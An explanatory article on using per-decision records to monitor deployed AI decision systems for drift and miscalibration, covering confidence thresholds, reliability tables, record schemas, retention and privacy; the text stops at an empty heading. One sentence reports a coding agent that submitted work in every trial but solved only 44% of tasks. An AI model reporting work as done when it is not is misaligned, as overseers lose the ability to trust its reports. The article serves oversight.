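# Using Records of Individual Decisions to Monitor Deployed AI Systems for Drift and Miscalibration

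## What a record of each decision can show that a single case cannot

A per-decision record is a structured entry that an organisation keeps about one decision a deployed AI system has made and the conditions under which the system made it. Insurers, lenders and online platforms use such systems to settle claims, judge loan applications and act on reports of abusive posts. A customer who wants to know why a lender refused a loan needs only their own record, but whoever runs the system needs all of them, because some faults only show up across thousands of cases, such as overconfidence or a new model that does slightly worse than the old one.

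### Acting alone or asking a person

The system usually reads a case, proposes a decision and attaches a confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that the proposal is right. If the score is at or above a threshold set by the system's owner, the system acts alone. If the score is below the threshold, the system escalates the case to a human reviewer. For example, a claim for a stolen bicycle with an unreadable receipt might score 0.62 and go to a claims handler. An override is a human decision that replaces the one the system proposed. If the system proposes to refuse the bicycle claim, the handler might override it by paying the claim after confirming the purchase with the shop.

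Real insurers already work roughly this way. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 and sends cases where the system is uncertain to human experts. Lemonade, a US insurer, puts its automated share at roughly 55% in its annual report for 2025. Its claims bot escalates both claims that raise concerns and claims it has no authority to settle, so an escalation does not always mean a low score. Much of the industry is further behind, at least with the newer tools. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, most still at the proof-of-concept stage.

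A hypothetical insurer uses a system that handles 10,000 claims a month and decides a claim without review when its confidence is 0.90 or more. In an ordinary month, 8,000 claims reach that threshold and the other 2,000 go to reviewers. Each review costs £10 and each wrong decision costs £100.

The 0.90 threshold follows from those two costs. If the scores are calibrated, a claim at exactly 0.90 has a one-in-ten chance of a £100 error, so acting alone costs £10 on average, the same as a review. Acting alone is cheaper than a review only above that score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, in general, the cheapest threshold is 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost, which for the invented insurer is 1 − 10/100. Their proof assumes that the scores are calibrated. It also ignores the cost of reviewers' mistakes and assumes that every error costs the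 same, which is crude for a business that handles both vet bills and house fires.

The hypothetical insurer can calculate its monthly review bill of £20,000 from the number of escalations. The cost of errors in the 8,000 automated decisions is much harder to determine.

### Outcomes, calibration, versions and drift

The insurer needs outcomes to count errors. An outcome (also called "ground truth" or a "label") is whatever later shows whether a decision was right. For example, a customer might appeal against a refusal, and an ombudsman might order the insurer to pay. Some outcomes take months, and some never come.

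Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. A well-calibrated system makes the right decision on about 95 of every 100 claims that it scores at 0.95. Language models are often poorly calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, including loan approvals and the moderation of Wikipedia comments, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

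In one study, GPT-5-mini estimated its average accuracy at 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. These errors cancelled out in the average, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed them.

A version is a fixed combination of model, prompt, tools and rules. If the invented insurer switches to a newer model on 1 March and changes nothing else, it runs a new version from that day. Such a switch can change decisions more than expected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined language models that grade the work of other systems. Any such model reverses some of its verdicts when it grades the same work twice, but changing versions raised the reversal rate by a further 12, 35 and 14 points in the three model families tested.

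It helps to record the threshold separately from the model version. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, keeps thresholds outside the model as a recorded policy, so that an owner can make the system more or less cautious without retraining it. If escalations double overnight, the records show whether someone changed the model or the threshold.

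A system can also go wrong when nobody has touched it. Drift is change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the system's performance. The literature separates two causes:

- Covariate shift is a change in the kinds of case arriving. A hard winter brings the invented insurer three times as many burst-pipe claims as usual, though the right decision on each is what it always was.
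- Concept drift is a change in which outcome follows from the same kind of case. A court rules that policies cover flooded basements, and a claim that the invented insurer rightly refused in May is one that it should pay in June.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift, using X for the case and Y for the outcome. Covariate shift changes P(X), the frequency of each kind of case, but not P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the case. Concept drift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). Both can happen at once, as when a flood brings extra claims and also leads to a court ruling that changes their outcomes.

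The terminology is not settled either. *CaDrift* (2026) treats covariate shift as a "virtual" form of concept drift, while *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) calls changes in the inputs "data drift". *CaDrift* also sorts drift by pace. The change after the court ruling would count as abrupt, and the change from winter pipes as recurrent, since it returns every year.

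### One claim against ten thousand

Suppose the invented insurer refuses a claim for a water-damaged laptop and the customer asks why. The record holds the system's input, the score (0.95), the threshold (0.90) and the version. A handler can use this to explain the refusal and, if it was a mistake, reverse it.

The handler cannot tell from this one record whether the system is still set correctly. Even a perfectly calibrated system gets about one in twenty of its decisions scored at 0.95 wrong, so a single refusal at that score proves little, whether it was right or wrong.

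Among 1,000 claims scored at about 0.95, a well-calibrated system should make about 50 errors. If the errors are independent of one another, chance alone would seldom push the count past about 65. A count of 120 would therefore mean that the scores are too high, which studying the laptop claim alone could not have shown.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates the same limit with an example from fraud detection. A payment gets a risk score of 0.72, where a higher score means more risk, unlike a confidence score. The system sends payments to review at 0.75, so this one goes through, and it later proves fraudulent. Solozobov says investigators should ask whether the model scored the payment correctly and whether 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of transaction. They need the payment's record to begin answering both questions, but they can't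 judge the threshold from one payment, because the answer depends on how many other payments of the same type scored just under 0.75 and how many of those were fraudulent.

Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for keeping a record of each decision, partly because the insurer will hear from people whose valid claims it refused but not from people whose invalid claims it paid. It is also hard on the people who complain. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in US government agencies, argues that steady monitoring costs less and does less damage than monitoring through lawsuits, where an agency checks its system only after someone has been harmed.

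Some organisations look at decisions in bulk. For food-spoilage claims in Australia, which arrive in waves after natural catastrophes, Allianz has dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes so that managers notice deviations early. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tracking other measures, including how often a system abstains, how often people override it, and incidents weighted by severity.

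Reading the records together can reveal three faults in particular. The first is threshold miscalibration, where the threshold sends the wrong cases to automation or to review, either because the scores are inaccurate or because the threshold does not fit the costs. The second is that one version performs worse than another, even after adjusting for case mix (the proportions of different kinds of case that each version decided). The third is concentrated escalation, where a few segments (groups of cases that share a recorded feature, such as claim type or region) account for a far larger share of escalations than of cases.

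### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) systematically sets out what to log about an automated decision so that somebody can examine it afterwards. It argues that research on accountability had focused too narrowly on explaining models, when the trouble with a decision often starts with the purpose somebody chose for the system or with how staff use it.

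Cobbe and colleagues based their approach on English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision mainly considers whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the result was right. That process begins well before the decision and extends to its consequences. Cobbe and colleagues divided automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and asked what people would have to record at each stage for a reviewer to assess it later. They called a process with such records "reviewable", and applied the term to single decisions as well as the whole process.

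Per-decision records belong to the decision-making stage. The three authors want them to include the inputs and outputs, what the human user saw, the system version, and what happened next. They insist on recording what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to depart from the manual. They are equally firm that nobody should record everything, because too much detail can overwhelm a reviewer and a large store of personal data is itself a danger.

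Cobbe and colleagues were mainly concerned with accountability to courts, regulators and the public. Checking a threshold against thousands of outcomes is a narrower, more statistical use of the same records. They touch on this use when they suggest reviewing sets of past decisions for skew or discrimination, but they do not work out how to do it.

There is still no standard format for decision records. The EU's AI Act calls for automatic logs in high-risk systems but prescribes no data format. Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 existing formats and proposed a new one because none linked the model's output to the rules applied, the hand-offs between systems and the human overrides. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes another, but acknowledges that software can confirm only that an entry is structured as a decision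 record, not that its contents would answer a reviewer's questions.

### What other documents leave out

Organisations keep plenty of other paperwork about their AI systems, and it is easy to assume that some of it already does this job.

A model card is a short, standard document that describes a trained model's intended use, test data, measured performance and known limitations. It does not record individual decisions, so unless someone revised it, the invented insurer's model card would be the same in June as in January, even if the claims had changed in between.

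Test results from before deployment come closer to a record of individual decisions, since they rest on many cases. Chandrasekaran's model, which can answer yes, no or "to be decided", got 82.6% of 44,597 test cases right. On a separate validation set, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points. Later monitoring can use figures like these as a baseline, but they hold only for the cases tested. Chandrasekaran says that each new domain needs its own calibration and validation, and that test results do not replace monitoring once the system is in use.

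Server health metrics, such as response times and crashes, do come from the live system, and engineers often collect them with OpenTelemetry, a common standard. Solozobov objects that such data describe what happened in the software but don't show whether the decision-making was adequate. The invented insurer's system could reply within a fifth of a second all day, without crashing, while refusing valid claims. The line between monitoring software and monitoring decisions is becoming less clear. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) has operations teams monitoring speed and cost, but also predictions, confidence and quality for separate slices of the data. Still, a chart of average confidence can only show that the average changed. To find out which claims changed it, an analyst needs the individual records.

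Incident databases collect reports of harm or near-harm, often from many organisations. An entry can contain more detail than any per-decision record, including a narrative and an account of the damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes reports from users and outside researchers as a way to catch signals that automated monitoring misses, in addition to monitoring the system for as long as it runs. However, an incident database omits the decisions that nobody reported. Twelve wrongful refusals could come from 100 refusals or 100,000, and without the total, nobody can calculate an error rate to compare with the confidence scores.

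## What the record must contain and how long it must be kept

A useful per-decision record needs about a dozen fields. Most of them cost almost nothing to save when the system decides, and some are impossible to recover later. For the stolen bicycle with the unreadable receipt, the invented insurer's record might look like this once everything is in:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | C-48213 |
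| Inputs | Reference to the claim form, policy and receipt photo as they stood on 14 May 2026 |
| Segment features | Theft; bicycle; £500–£1,000; North West; filed by app |
| Confidence score | 0.62 |
| Threshold in force | 0.90 |
| Version | Version 2 |
| Proposed decision | Refuse |
| Reason for escalation | Score below threshold |
| Reviewer's verdict | Pay: the shop confirmed the purchase |
| Final decision | Pay £640 |
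| Time | Proposal 14 May 2026, 10:42; final decision 15 May 2026, 09:30 |
| Later outcome | Spot check on 2 September 2026 found the payment correct |

### What fails without each field

Each record needs a case identifier so that analysts can match the decision to its eventual outcome. If an ombudsman rules on a claim nine months after the decision, the ruling will carry a claim number, and analysts can match it to a score only if the record contains that number. The identifier also reveals duplicates. If a customer resubmits a refused claim twice, the system makes three decisions about one loss, and an analyst who counts them as three separate claims will overestimate the amount of evidence.

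The outcome slot starts empty, and an empty slot must mean "not known yet". Suppose the invented insurer makes 8,000 automated decisions in an ordinary month. Three months later it has outcomes for 1,500 of them, and 60 of those were wrong. The error rate among the known cases is 4%, but software that treats every blank as a correct decision will report 60 out of 8,000, or 0.75%. The slot should also hold the outcome's date and source, since a spot check and a complaint are different kinds of evidence.

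The inputs let an investigator distinguish faulty decision logic from bad data. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that should have had a risk score of 0.85 but got 0.62 because the system used stale data, so it fell below the review threshold. The record shows only the data the system received, so someone has to compare the saved inputs with the original source to find any errors. The record needs a copy of the inputs, because a link to a customer file that changes every week won't preserve them. The insurer also needs the old inputs if it wants to test a new version of the system on last year's claims.

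Without segment features such as claim type, an analyst can't tell whether a month's extra errors came from a worse system or from more burst-pipe claims, or whether escalations are concentrated in travel claims. The record should keep these features as they were known at the time of the decision, because handlers often reclassify claims afterwards. If they move a batch from "lost" to "stolen" after review, the system will appear to have performed poorly on thefts, even though those claims were labelled "lost" when it processed them.

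The record must give the confidence score as a number, because nobody can use the word "high" to check calibration or work out what a threshold of 0.93 would have done. It must also include the threshold in force at the time. If the invented insurer raised its threshold to 0.95 for a fortnight, claims scoring 0.92 went to reviewers during that period, and an analyst who assumes 0.90 throughout will look for a fault in the routing software. The record must also identify the exact model version so that analysts can compare an old model with a new one. "Latest" is not enough, because a supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name.

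If the database keeps only the final decision, the bicycle claim appears as an ordinary payment. Nobody can see that the system would have refused it, so nobody can count overrides or measure how well the system does on claims that are hard for it. The record also needs the reason for escalation, which is easy to forget and, as with Lemonade's bot, isn't always a low score. If 300 house-fire claims go to reviewers because they exceed a payment limit, changing the confidence threshold won't affect them.

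The reviewer's verdict needs its own field, separate from the outcome, because reviewers can be wrong. Solozobov would also record how long the reviewer took to override the system, since a very short time may mean the reviewer barely considered the case, though he calls this only a partial signal. Each record also needs a timestamp, because analysts must put decisions in order to detect drift or connect it to an event such as a court ruling.

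### The Decision Event Schema

The most detailed published design for such a record is Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, written in JSON Schema, a standard way of defining the structure of data files. It addresses what he calls the Fragmented Trace Problem, in which the evidence about one decision is scattered across several layers of software that may not share even an identifier. The schema joins four layers. At the invented insurer, the machine-learning layer would log the score of 0.62, and the rules layer would log that the policy covers bicycles up to £1,000. A third layer would cover the coupling between systems, such as the hand-off from the claims software to the handlers' queue. The governance layer would record who overrode the system and why.

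The schema puts all of this into a single record with six groups of fields. Solozobov designed each group to resist a particular way records decay, an idea he took from studies of how safety procedures drift from daily practice.

| Field group | What it holds | The decay it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Identifier, type of decision, trigger, inputs with their sources and versions | Logged inputs that no longer match the real ones |
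| Decision logic | Rules applied, model identifier, prediction, confidence, final output | A logged decision path that differs from the live system's |
| Decision boundary | Earlier decisions that fed into this one, systems that will use it, what happens if a link fails | Gaps that open as more systems join |
| Quality indicators | Overall confidence, date of last calibration, completeness and age of the data, risk level | Quality measures that lapse under pressure |
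| Human override record | Who overrode the system, both outputs, the reason, the time taken | Overrides so routine that nobody reviews them |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, hash chain, completeness tier, retention period | The widening gap between decision and outcome |

The hash chain in the last row guards against tampering. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the code. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who edits an old record breaks the chain at that point. This complicates monitoring, because outcomes arrive after the software has sealed the record. Solozobov solves this by writing late information into a new record that cites the original decision's identifier. The last row of the bicycle record would be a separate entry.

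Because full records are bulky, the schema has three tiers of completeness:

- A lightweight record takes roughly 200 to 500 bytes and holds ten required fields: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic used, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, a sequence number, the hash chain and the tier.
- A sampled record takes 2 to 5 kilobytes and adds the context and a shortened account of the logic. Solozobov intends it for decisions that cross an alert level, such as low confidence or high risk.
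- A full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, fills all six groups and is for high-stakes or anomalous decisions.

The ten required fields include neither the confidence score nor the model version, and no tier has a named field for the threshold in force. The record format does include a list of thresholds that the case breached and a hash of the system's configuration, but a changed hash shows only that some setting changed. The insurer would need to have kept every old configuration to find out which one.

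Solozobov found the roughly 25 existing formats by searching four academic databases for machine-readable schemas. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for applying written rules. It records a rule's version, input and result, but no confidence score or overrides. A format for clinical AI includes the model's version and confidence but lacks other things Solozobov wanted, such as the links between systems. His conclusion that only the new schema covers all four layers is less impressive because he chose the layers and then built the schema to cover them.

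The evaluation was analytical, not a field trial. Solozobov took published speeds for five kinds of tamper-evident logging and estimated how much larger records would slow them down. The slowest, a simple hash chain, would handle 3 to 13 full records a second by his estimate. That is fast enough for the invented insurer, which decides a claim about every four minutes. It is harder to know whether staff would fill in the fields honestly, and Solozobov admits that his schema could become a ritual like the paperwork it is meant to improve on.

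### Why routine cases need records too

The tiers save space on the cases that seem least interesting, but they lose the denominator, the total against which an analyst counts errors or escalations. Suppose the invented insurer writes full records for its 2,000 escalated claims and lightweight ones for the 8,000 it automates. The lightweight records hold no scores, so nobody can check whether claims scored at 0.95 are right 95% of the time. An analyst could still study lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, because the claims between those scores all went to reviewers and have full records, but could not study raising it to 0.95, because the claims affected have no recorded scores.

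Comparisons between segments also become unreliable if the record omits claims that were not sent to review. If 300 travel claims went to reviewers, that could be half of 600 or a tenth of 3,000. When a fifth of all claims go to review, only the first would be alarming. Recording only high-risk cases is worse, because the errors that matter most may be among cases the system wrongly classified as safe.

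Solozobov designed the tiers mainly to reconstruct decisions after something goes wrong. He recommends at least the middle tier for every decision made by a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. A monitoring team could also keep the lightweight record and add the score, threshold, version and segment features. At perhaps 100 bytes a claim, the extra fields for 8,000 claims would take up less than a megabyte a month.

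Saving the full inputs is more expensive, so it helps to save them for only a random sample of decisions, provided that each decision's probability of selection is known. The invented insurer could keep complete files for all escalated claims and one in ten automated claims, and write the probability into each record. Each of the 800 sampled automated claims would then count ten times, to represent all 8,000. A plain random sample of all claims would catch too few rare cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates this with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defects. A sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling the rare kinds more heavily solves this, but the analyst must then reweight the results, which is impossible without a record of the probabilities.

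### Other formats

Chandrasekaran's record for the model that can answer yes, no or "to be decided" is much smaller than Solozobov's, but it does store the threshold with each decision. It also holds the input's identifier, the model version, the version of the routing policy, the final answer and the probability of each possible answer. With all the probabilities stored, an analyst can work out how every past case would be routed under different thresholds without running the model again. For example, if the model gives yes 0.55, no 0.15 and "to be decided" 0.30, the case goes to a person when every threshold is 0.60, but the system acts on the yes when every threshold is 0.50. However, the listed fields include neither a reviewer's verdict nor the outcome, so an analyst can't tell from them whether a case was routed well.

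*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a protocol that divides the evidence about one decision into four kinds of linked record. A Decision record covers what the system decided and on what basis. A Control record covers the instruction that one system sent or another received, an Execution record covers what the receiving software reports having done, and an Effect record covers what somebody observed afterwards. These distinctions matter for monitoring because a good decision can be carried out wrongly. If the invented insurer's system approves a claim and the bank rejects the transfer, the customer will complain about not being paid, and an analyst with only the Decision record may blame the model. AIREP also compares a hash of the authorised action with a hash of the executed one, which would expose a payment of £6,400 where the system had authorised £640.

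AIREP records carry digital signatures. Abak stresses that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it, but that the holder of a key can sign a false report. Each record names the policy behind a decision, but the protocol doesn't require a copy of that policy as it stood, so an analyst who later checks thresholds may be unable to repeat the decision under the old rules. Abak lists no confidence score among the Decision fields, though an extension could carry one. The protocol is still experimental, and no two outside teams have yet tested a producer and a verifier of its records together on the same version.

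*Record Sufficiency* requires that someone with only the record and the items it cites be able to explain the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The record's statements about the decision must also be true. The paper derives ten questions from these requirements. The bicycle record answers most of them, but it omits where to lodge a challenge and what the decision does not establish, information that would matter more to a customer than to a statistician.

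Requiring a field does not ensure that it will hold useful information. In the paper's tests, Brandes reduced a record to the emptiest form that the format's basic validation would accept, and all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions were blank. Stricter checks caught that record, but when he rewrote a split vote as a unanimous one, the false record passed all his checks. He also examined 25 real statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain restrictions on content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One had the French word for "empty" in a required field. In another, staff had copied the date of the decision into the field for the date of the content so that the upload would work.

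That copied date would pass any automated check and distort an analysis of drift without anyone noticing. The best protection is to compare the records with data that the decision system doesn't write. For example, the invented insurer could match its recorded payments against the bank's ledger.

### One claim, forty tool calls

So far a decision has been a single event. Suppose the invented insurer uses an AI agent, a language model that works in steps and calls other software. To settle one storm-damage claim, the agent makes forty tool calls, such as looking up the policy, fetching weather data, comparing repair quotes and asking the customer for another photo. It then approves £2,300. The insurer could count this as one decision or as forty.

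For calibration, a claim that the agent handles in forty calls should count as one decision, because only the settlement is later proved right or wrong. An ombudsman won't rule on whether the agent should have used a different weather station. Counting each call separately would also make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A hundred claims would fill 4,000 rows but yield only 100 settlement outcomes, and misreading the policy at the third call could spoil the next 37. Complicated claims would also carry more weight than simple ones because they took more steps.

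A single record, however, doesn't show where the agent went wrong, and some steps have their own consequences. If the agent reports the customer to a fraud register at call 22, that decision needs its own record even if the claim is paid in full. Solozobov proposes linked parent and child records for systems in which one agent delegates to others. Each agent would log the task it received, the constraints it checked, the work it passed on and what it produced. The proposal is untested, and he expects it to fail where an agent relies on a commercial model whose supplier won't provide such records. He also judged that a model combined with written rules could fill three of his schema's six groups from the data it already produces, while a system of cooperating agents could fill none.

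Security engineers have good reason to look at each step. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. For example, an agent that has read confidential files may need to be stopped from sending data outside the company later in the same session, even if that would normally be allowed. So the insurer might approve or block single steps but measure calibration on whole settlements.

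Agents also crash and restart. Jarmak treats a retry as a new attempt at the same piece of work, so a claim that the agent settles on its third attempt is one decision with three attempts. She also requires independent evidence, rather than the agent's own report, to mark work as complete. In tests of coding agents she describes, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

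This makes the agent's overall confidence hard to define. Multiplying the confidence of forty steps at 0.99 each gives 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the invented insurer would send the claim to a reviewer even though every step looked nearly certain. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the settlement. But the agent may correct at call 15 a mistake it made at call 9, and some mistakes don't matter. Using the lowest score of any step gives 0.99, which ignores how small risks add up. The agent could state its confidence at the end, but Solozobov argues that such reports need outside support, such as auditable calibration data or a check for consistency between agents.

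The most practical choice is probably a single confidence score for the whole settlement, obtained the same way every time and checked against the outcomes of past settlements. The version in the record should also cover how the score is obtained, because if the insurer rewords the question that asks the agent how sure it is, a score of 0.90 may no longer mean the same thing.

### Waiting for outcomes

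If the insurer deletes a record before the outcome arrives, it can never use that decision to check the threshold. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". His simulations used blind periods of 30 to 180 days, and he puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years. Card fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks, when customers notice charges they didn't make, but payment companies commonly watch a fraud model for 120 days or more before judging it. Loans can take longer than card fraud, since a borrower may keep up the payments for a year or two and then default. A lender that deletes its records after twelve months can check its decisions only against defaults that happened within that time.

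Some outcomes also become known sooner than others. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out that fraudulent payments are discovered quickly, while most genuine ones are confirmed only after a fixed period. For example, a bank might handle 1,000 payments, of which 20 are frauds that customers report within a month and 980 are genuine payments that it confirms on day 120. If the bank deletes each record after 60 days, the only records with known outcomes will be of frauds.

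Records should therefore be kept at least until the slowest outcome that matters is known. If ombudsman rulings reach the hypothetical insurer up to a year after a decision, it needs to keep May's records until the following May, plus some time for analysis. Comparing this winter's burst-pipe claims with last winter's requires keeping records for most of another year. Legal minimums can be much shorter. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

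Whatever a record refers to has to remain available for as long as the record is kept. The label "version 2" is useless once somebody has overwritten the prompt it refers to, and the insurer can't rerun that version if the supplier withdraws the model.

### Privacy and deletion

Organisations have good reasons not to keep everything for years. A claims file can contain medical reports, home addresses and photographs of somebody's bedroom, all of which could leak while the file is kept. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased.

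Storage cost is a weaker objection for a company the size of the invented insurer. Its 10,000 monthly claims would take about 200 megabytes even if every record reached the 20-kilobyte maximum, although the photographs and documents behind them need much more. A payment network that made 100,000 decisions a second would write around 170 terabytes of full records a day, so it would have good reason to economise.

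One partial remedy is to replace personal details with hashes. Solozobov recommends this for inputs, since an auditor can still confirm that two records used the same data. But once the original is gone, nobody can read the data back from the hash. Hashing also protects less than it appears to, because, as Abak warns, someone can guess the original by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a laptop can try them all in a moment. Using a secret key to compute the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, but anyone who holds the records can still use a stable identifier to link one person's claims over many years.

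Solozobov also suggests encrypting each customer's data with a separate key. When the customer has a right to erasure, the insurer destroys that key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. Until then, authorised staff can read the original inputs, which they couldn't do if only a hash were stored.

For monitoring, the most useful remedy is to delete the raw inputs and keep the fields derived from them. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) simulates a system that keeps only a time, a score and a yes-or-no outcome for each resolved case. Those three fields are enough to estimate the average cost of errors at a nearby threshold. For each case, the software checks which side of the new threshold the score falls on and adds the relevant cost if the resulting decision would have been wrong. The invented insurer would also want to keep the version, the old threshold and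 the segment features, but it would not need the customer's name or the photo of the receipt.

Once the original claim files are deleted, nobody can run a new model on them or group the claims by a feature that wasn't saved. Suppose the hypothetical insurer deletes its receipt photos in June, and in August an analyst begins to suspect that unreadable receipts are causing the errors. The analyst can test this only if "receipt unreadable" was already saved as a segment feature. But saving every feature that might be useful brings back the privacy risk, because enough details will identify a person without a name. A claim for a £9,000 bicycle stolen in a village of 200 people, for example, would identify the claimant. Using broader value bands and larger regions reduces that risk but makes the segments less precise.

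Deletion requests can also distort the results. Customers who have disputed a refusal may be more likely to ask for erasure, and if their records are deleted entirely, the error rate will seem to fall. Before deleting such a record, the insurer could add the decision to an anonymous monthly count by broad claim type, score band and outcome, provided each group is large enough that no individual can be identified.

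## How records reveal a wrongly set threshold

Suppose the invented insurer finds that wrong automated decisions are costing it more than they should. Its threshold is letting through claims that a handler ought to have seen, which can happen for three quite different reasons:

- The scores are off. The system gives 0.92 to claims that it gets right only 84% of the time.
- The cut-off never fitted the costs. Somebody copied 0.90 from pet insurance to house insurance, where a wrong decision costs £500 instead of £100.
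- The costs have changed. The threshold was right last year, but a new compensation rule has since doubled the cost of an error.

All three look the same in the accounts but need different repairs. The records can help tell them apart, most easily when the insurer knows the outcome of every claim. Insurers rarely do, but assuming it simplifies the arithmetic.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the chance that the system's proposal on a claim is right. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the insurer pays for a review, whatever p is. Review is cheaper when

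cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of error,

which rearranges to p < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error). With the invented insurer's £10 reviews and £100 errors, this gives the 0.90 it already uses. On a claim with a 0.86 chance of being right, acting alone costs £14 on average, £4 more than a review. At 0.97 it costs only £3.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses a 1970 version of the rule, known as Chow's rule. This version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and c to a review, and the machine acts only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 1 − c. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the machine acts at a probability of either 0.88 or 0.96.

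A wrong score therefore does harm only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If the invented insurer's system gives 0.99 to a claim whose true chance is 0.97, the decision stays the same. If it gives 0.92 to a claim whose true chance is 0.87, it decides the claim without a review, at an expected cost of £13, which is £3 more than a review would cost.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove what happens when every score is off by the same amount, μ. A case with true chance p then gets a score of p + μ, so the system escalates it when p is below the threshold minus μ. If the invented insurer's scores are all 0.05 too high, its threshold of 0.90 works like 0.85. The system then acts alone on claims with a true chance between 0.85 and 0.90, at an expected cost of £10 to £15 each, when a review would have cost £10. If the scores are all 0.05 too low, 0.90 works like 0.95, and the insurer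 spends £10 reviewing claims on which acting alone would have cost an expected £5 to £10. The expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero. Real scores are seldom off by the same amount everywhere, so the μ that matters is the one near the threshold.

The example has so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) covers models that pass cases to other models, but its rule also works for fallible people: deferring is worthwhile only if the second decision-maker's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of deferring. If the invented insurer's handlers get 3% of reviewed claims wrong, a review raises the chance of a right decision from p to 0.97. A review costs £10, a tenth as much as an error, so it is worth paying for only when 0.97 − p is more than 0.10, and the best threshold falls to 0.87. At that threshold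 both options cost an average of £13, because a review costs £10 plus £3 for the handlers' mistakes, and acting alone carries a 13% chance of a £100 error.

The best threshold falls by 0.01 for each additional percentage point of reviewer error. The relevant error rate is for claims near the threshold, which are likely to be harder than the typical claim. If reviewers get 8% of those claims wrong, the best threshold is 0.82. The insurer can measure this error rate if it records the reviewer's verdict separately from the outcome.

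### The claims just above the cut-off

To check the scores, an analyst can sort past decisions into bands by score, then compare the average score in each band with the share of decisions that turned out right. The result is called a reliability table. Here is one for a month of the invented insurer's automated claims:

| Score (invented data) | Claims | Mean score | Share right | Wrong decisions | Error cost per claim |
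|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 | 1,200 | 0.925 | 84% | 192 | £16.00 |
| Above 0.95 | 6,800 | 0.98 | 98.5% | 102 | £1.50 |
| All automated claims | 8,000 | 0.972 | 96.3% | 294 | £3.68 |

In the bottom row, the system is right 96.3% of the time and 97.2% confident on average, a gap of less than one point, so it looks well calibrated. Errors cost £3.68 a claim and a review costs £10, so automation appears to save money.

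In the band in the top row, the invented insurer pays £16 a claim in errors to avoid a £10 review. Over 1,200 claims a month, it loses £7,200. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would cut its monthly bill for reviews and errors from £49,400 to £42,200. If handlers get 3% of claims wrong, a review costs £13 once their errors are included, but raising the threshold still saves £3,600 a month.

The overall average doesn't show this because only 15% of the automated claims fall in the lower band, and the system is slightly underconfident on the rest. Even a more sensitive average would be the wrong figure to use, because moving a threshold a little affects only the claims near it.

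Accuracy may also vary within the band. Suppose the invented insurer splits the band in half and finds that the system gets 76% of the 600 claims scored below 0.925 right and 92% of the 600 above. Reviewing only the lower half would save £8,400, more than the £7,200 from reviewing the whole band, because automating the upper half costs less than reviewing it. Narrower bands locate the threshold more precisely, but each contains fewer claims, so chance affects the result more.

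The claims just below the cut-off need the same check, since scores can also be too low. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested a language model that assigns patients to lines of therapy, which are successive courses of treatment. Reviewers corrected its assignments in stages and needed to know when they could stop. Estimates based on the model's stated confidence put the remaining error above 5% until reviewers had checked 84% of the patients, but the true error had fallen below 5% by the time they had checked 63%. Relying on those estimates would have led them to check about a fifth of the patients unnecessarily.

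### When the scores are right and the costs are wrong

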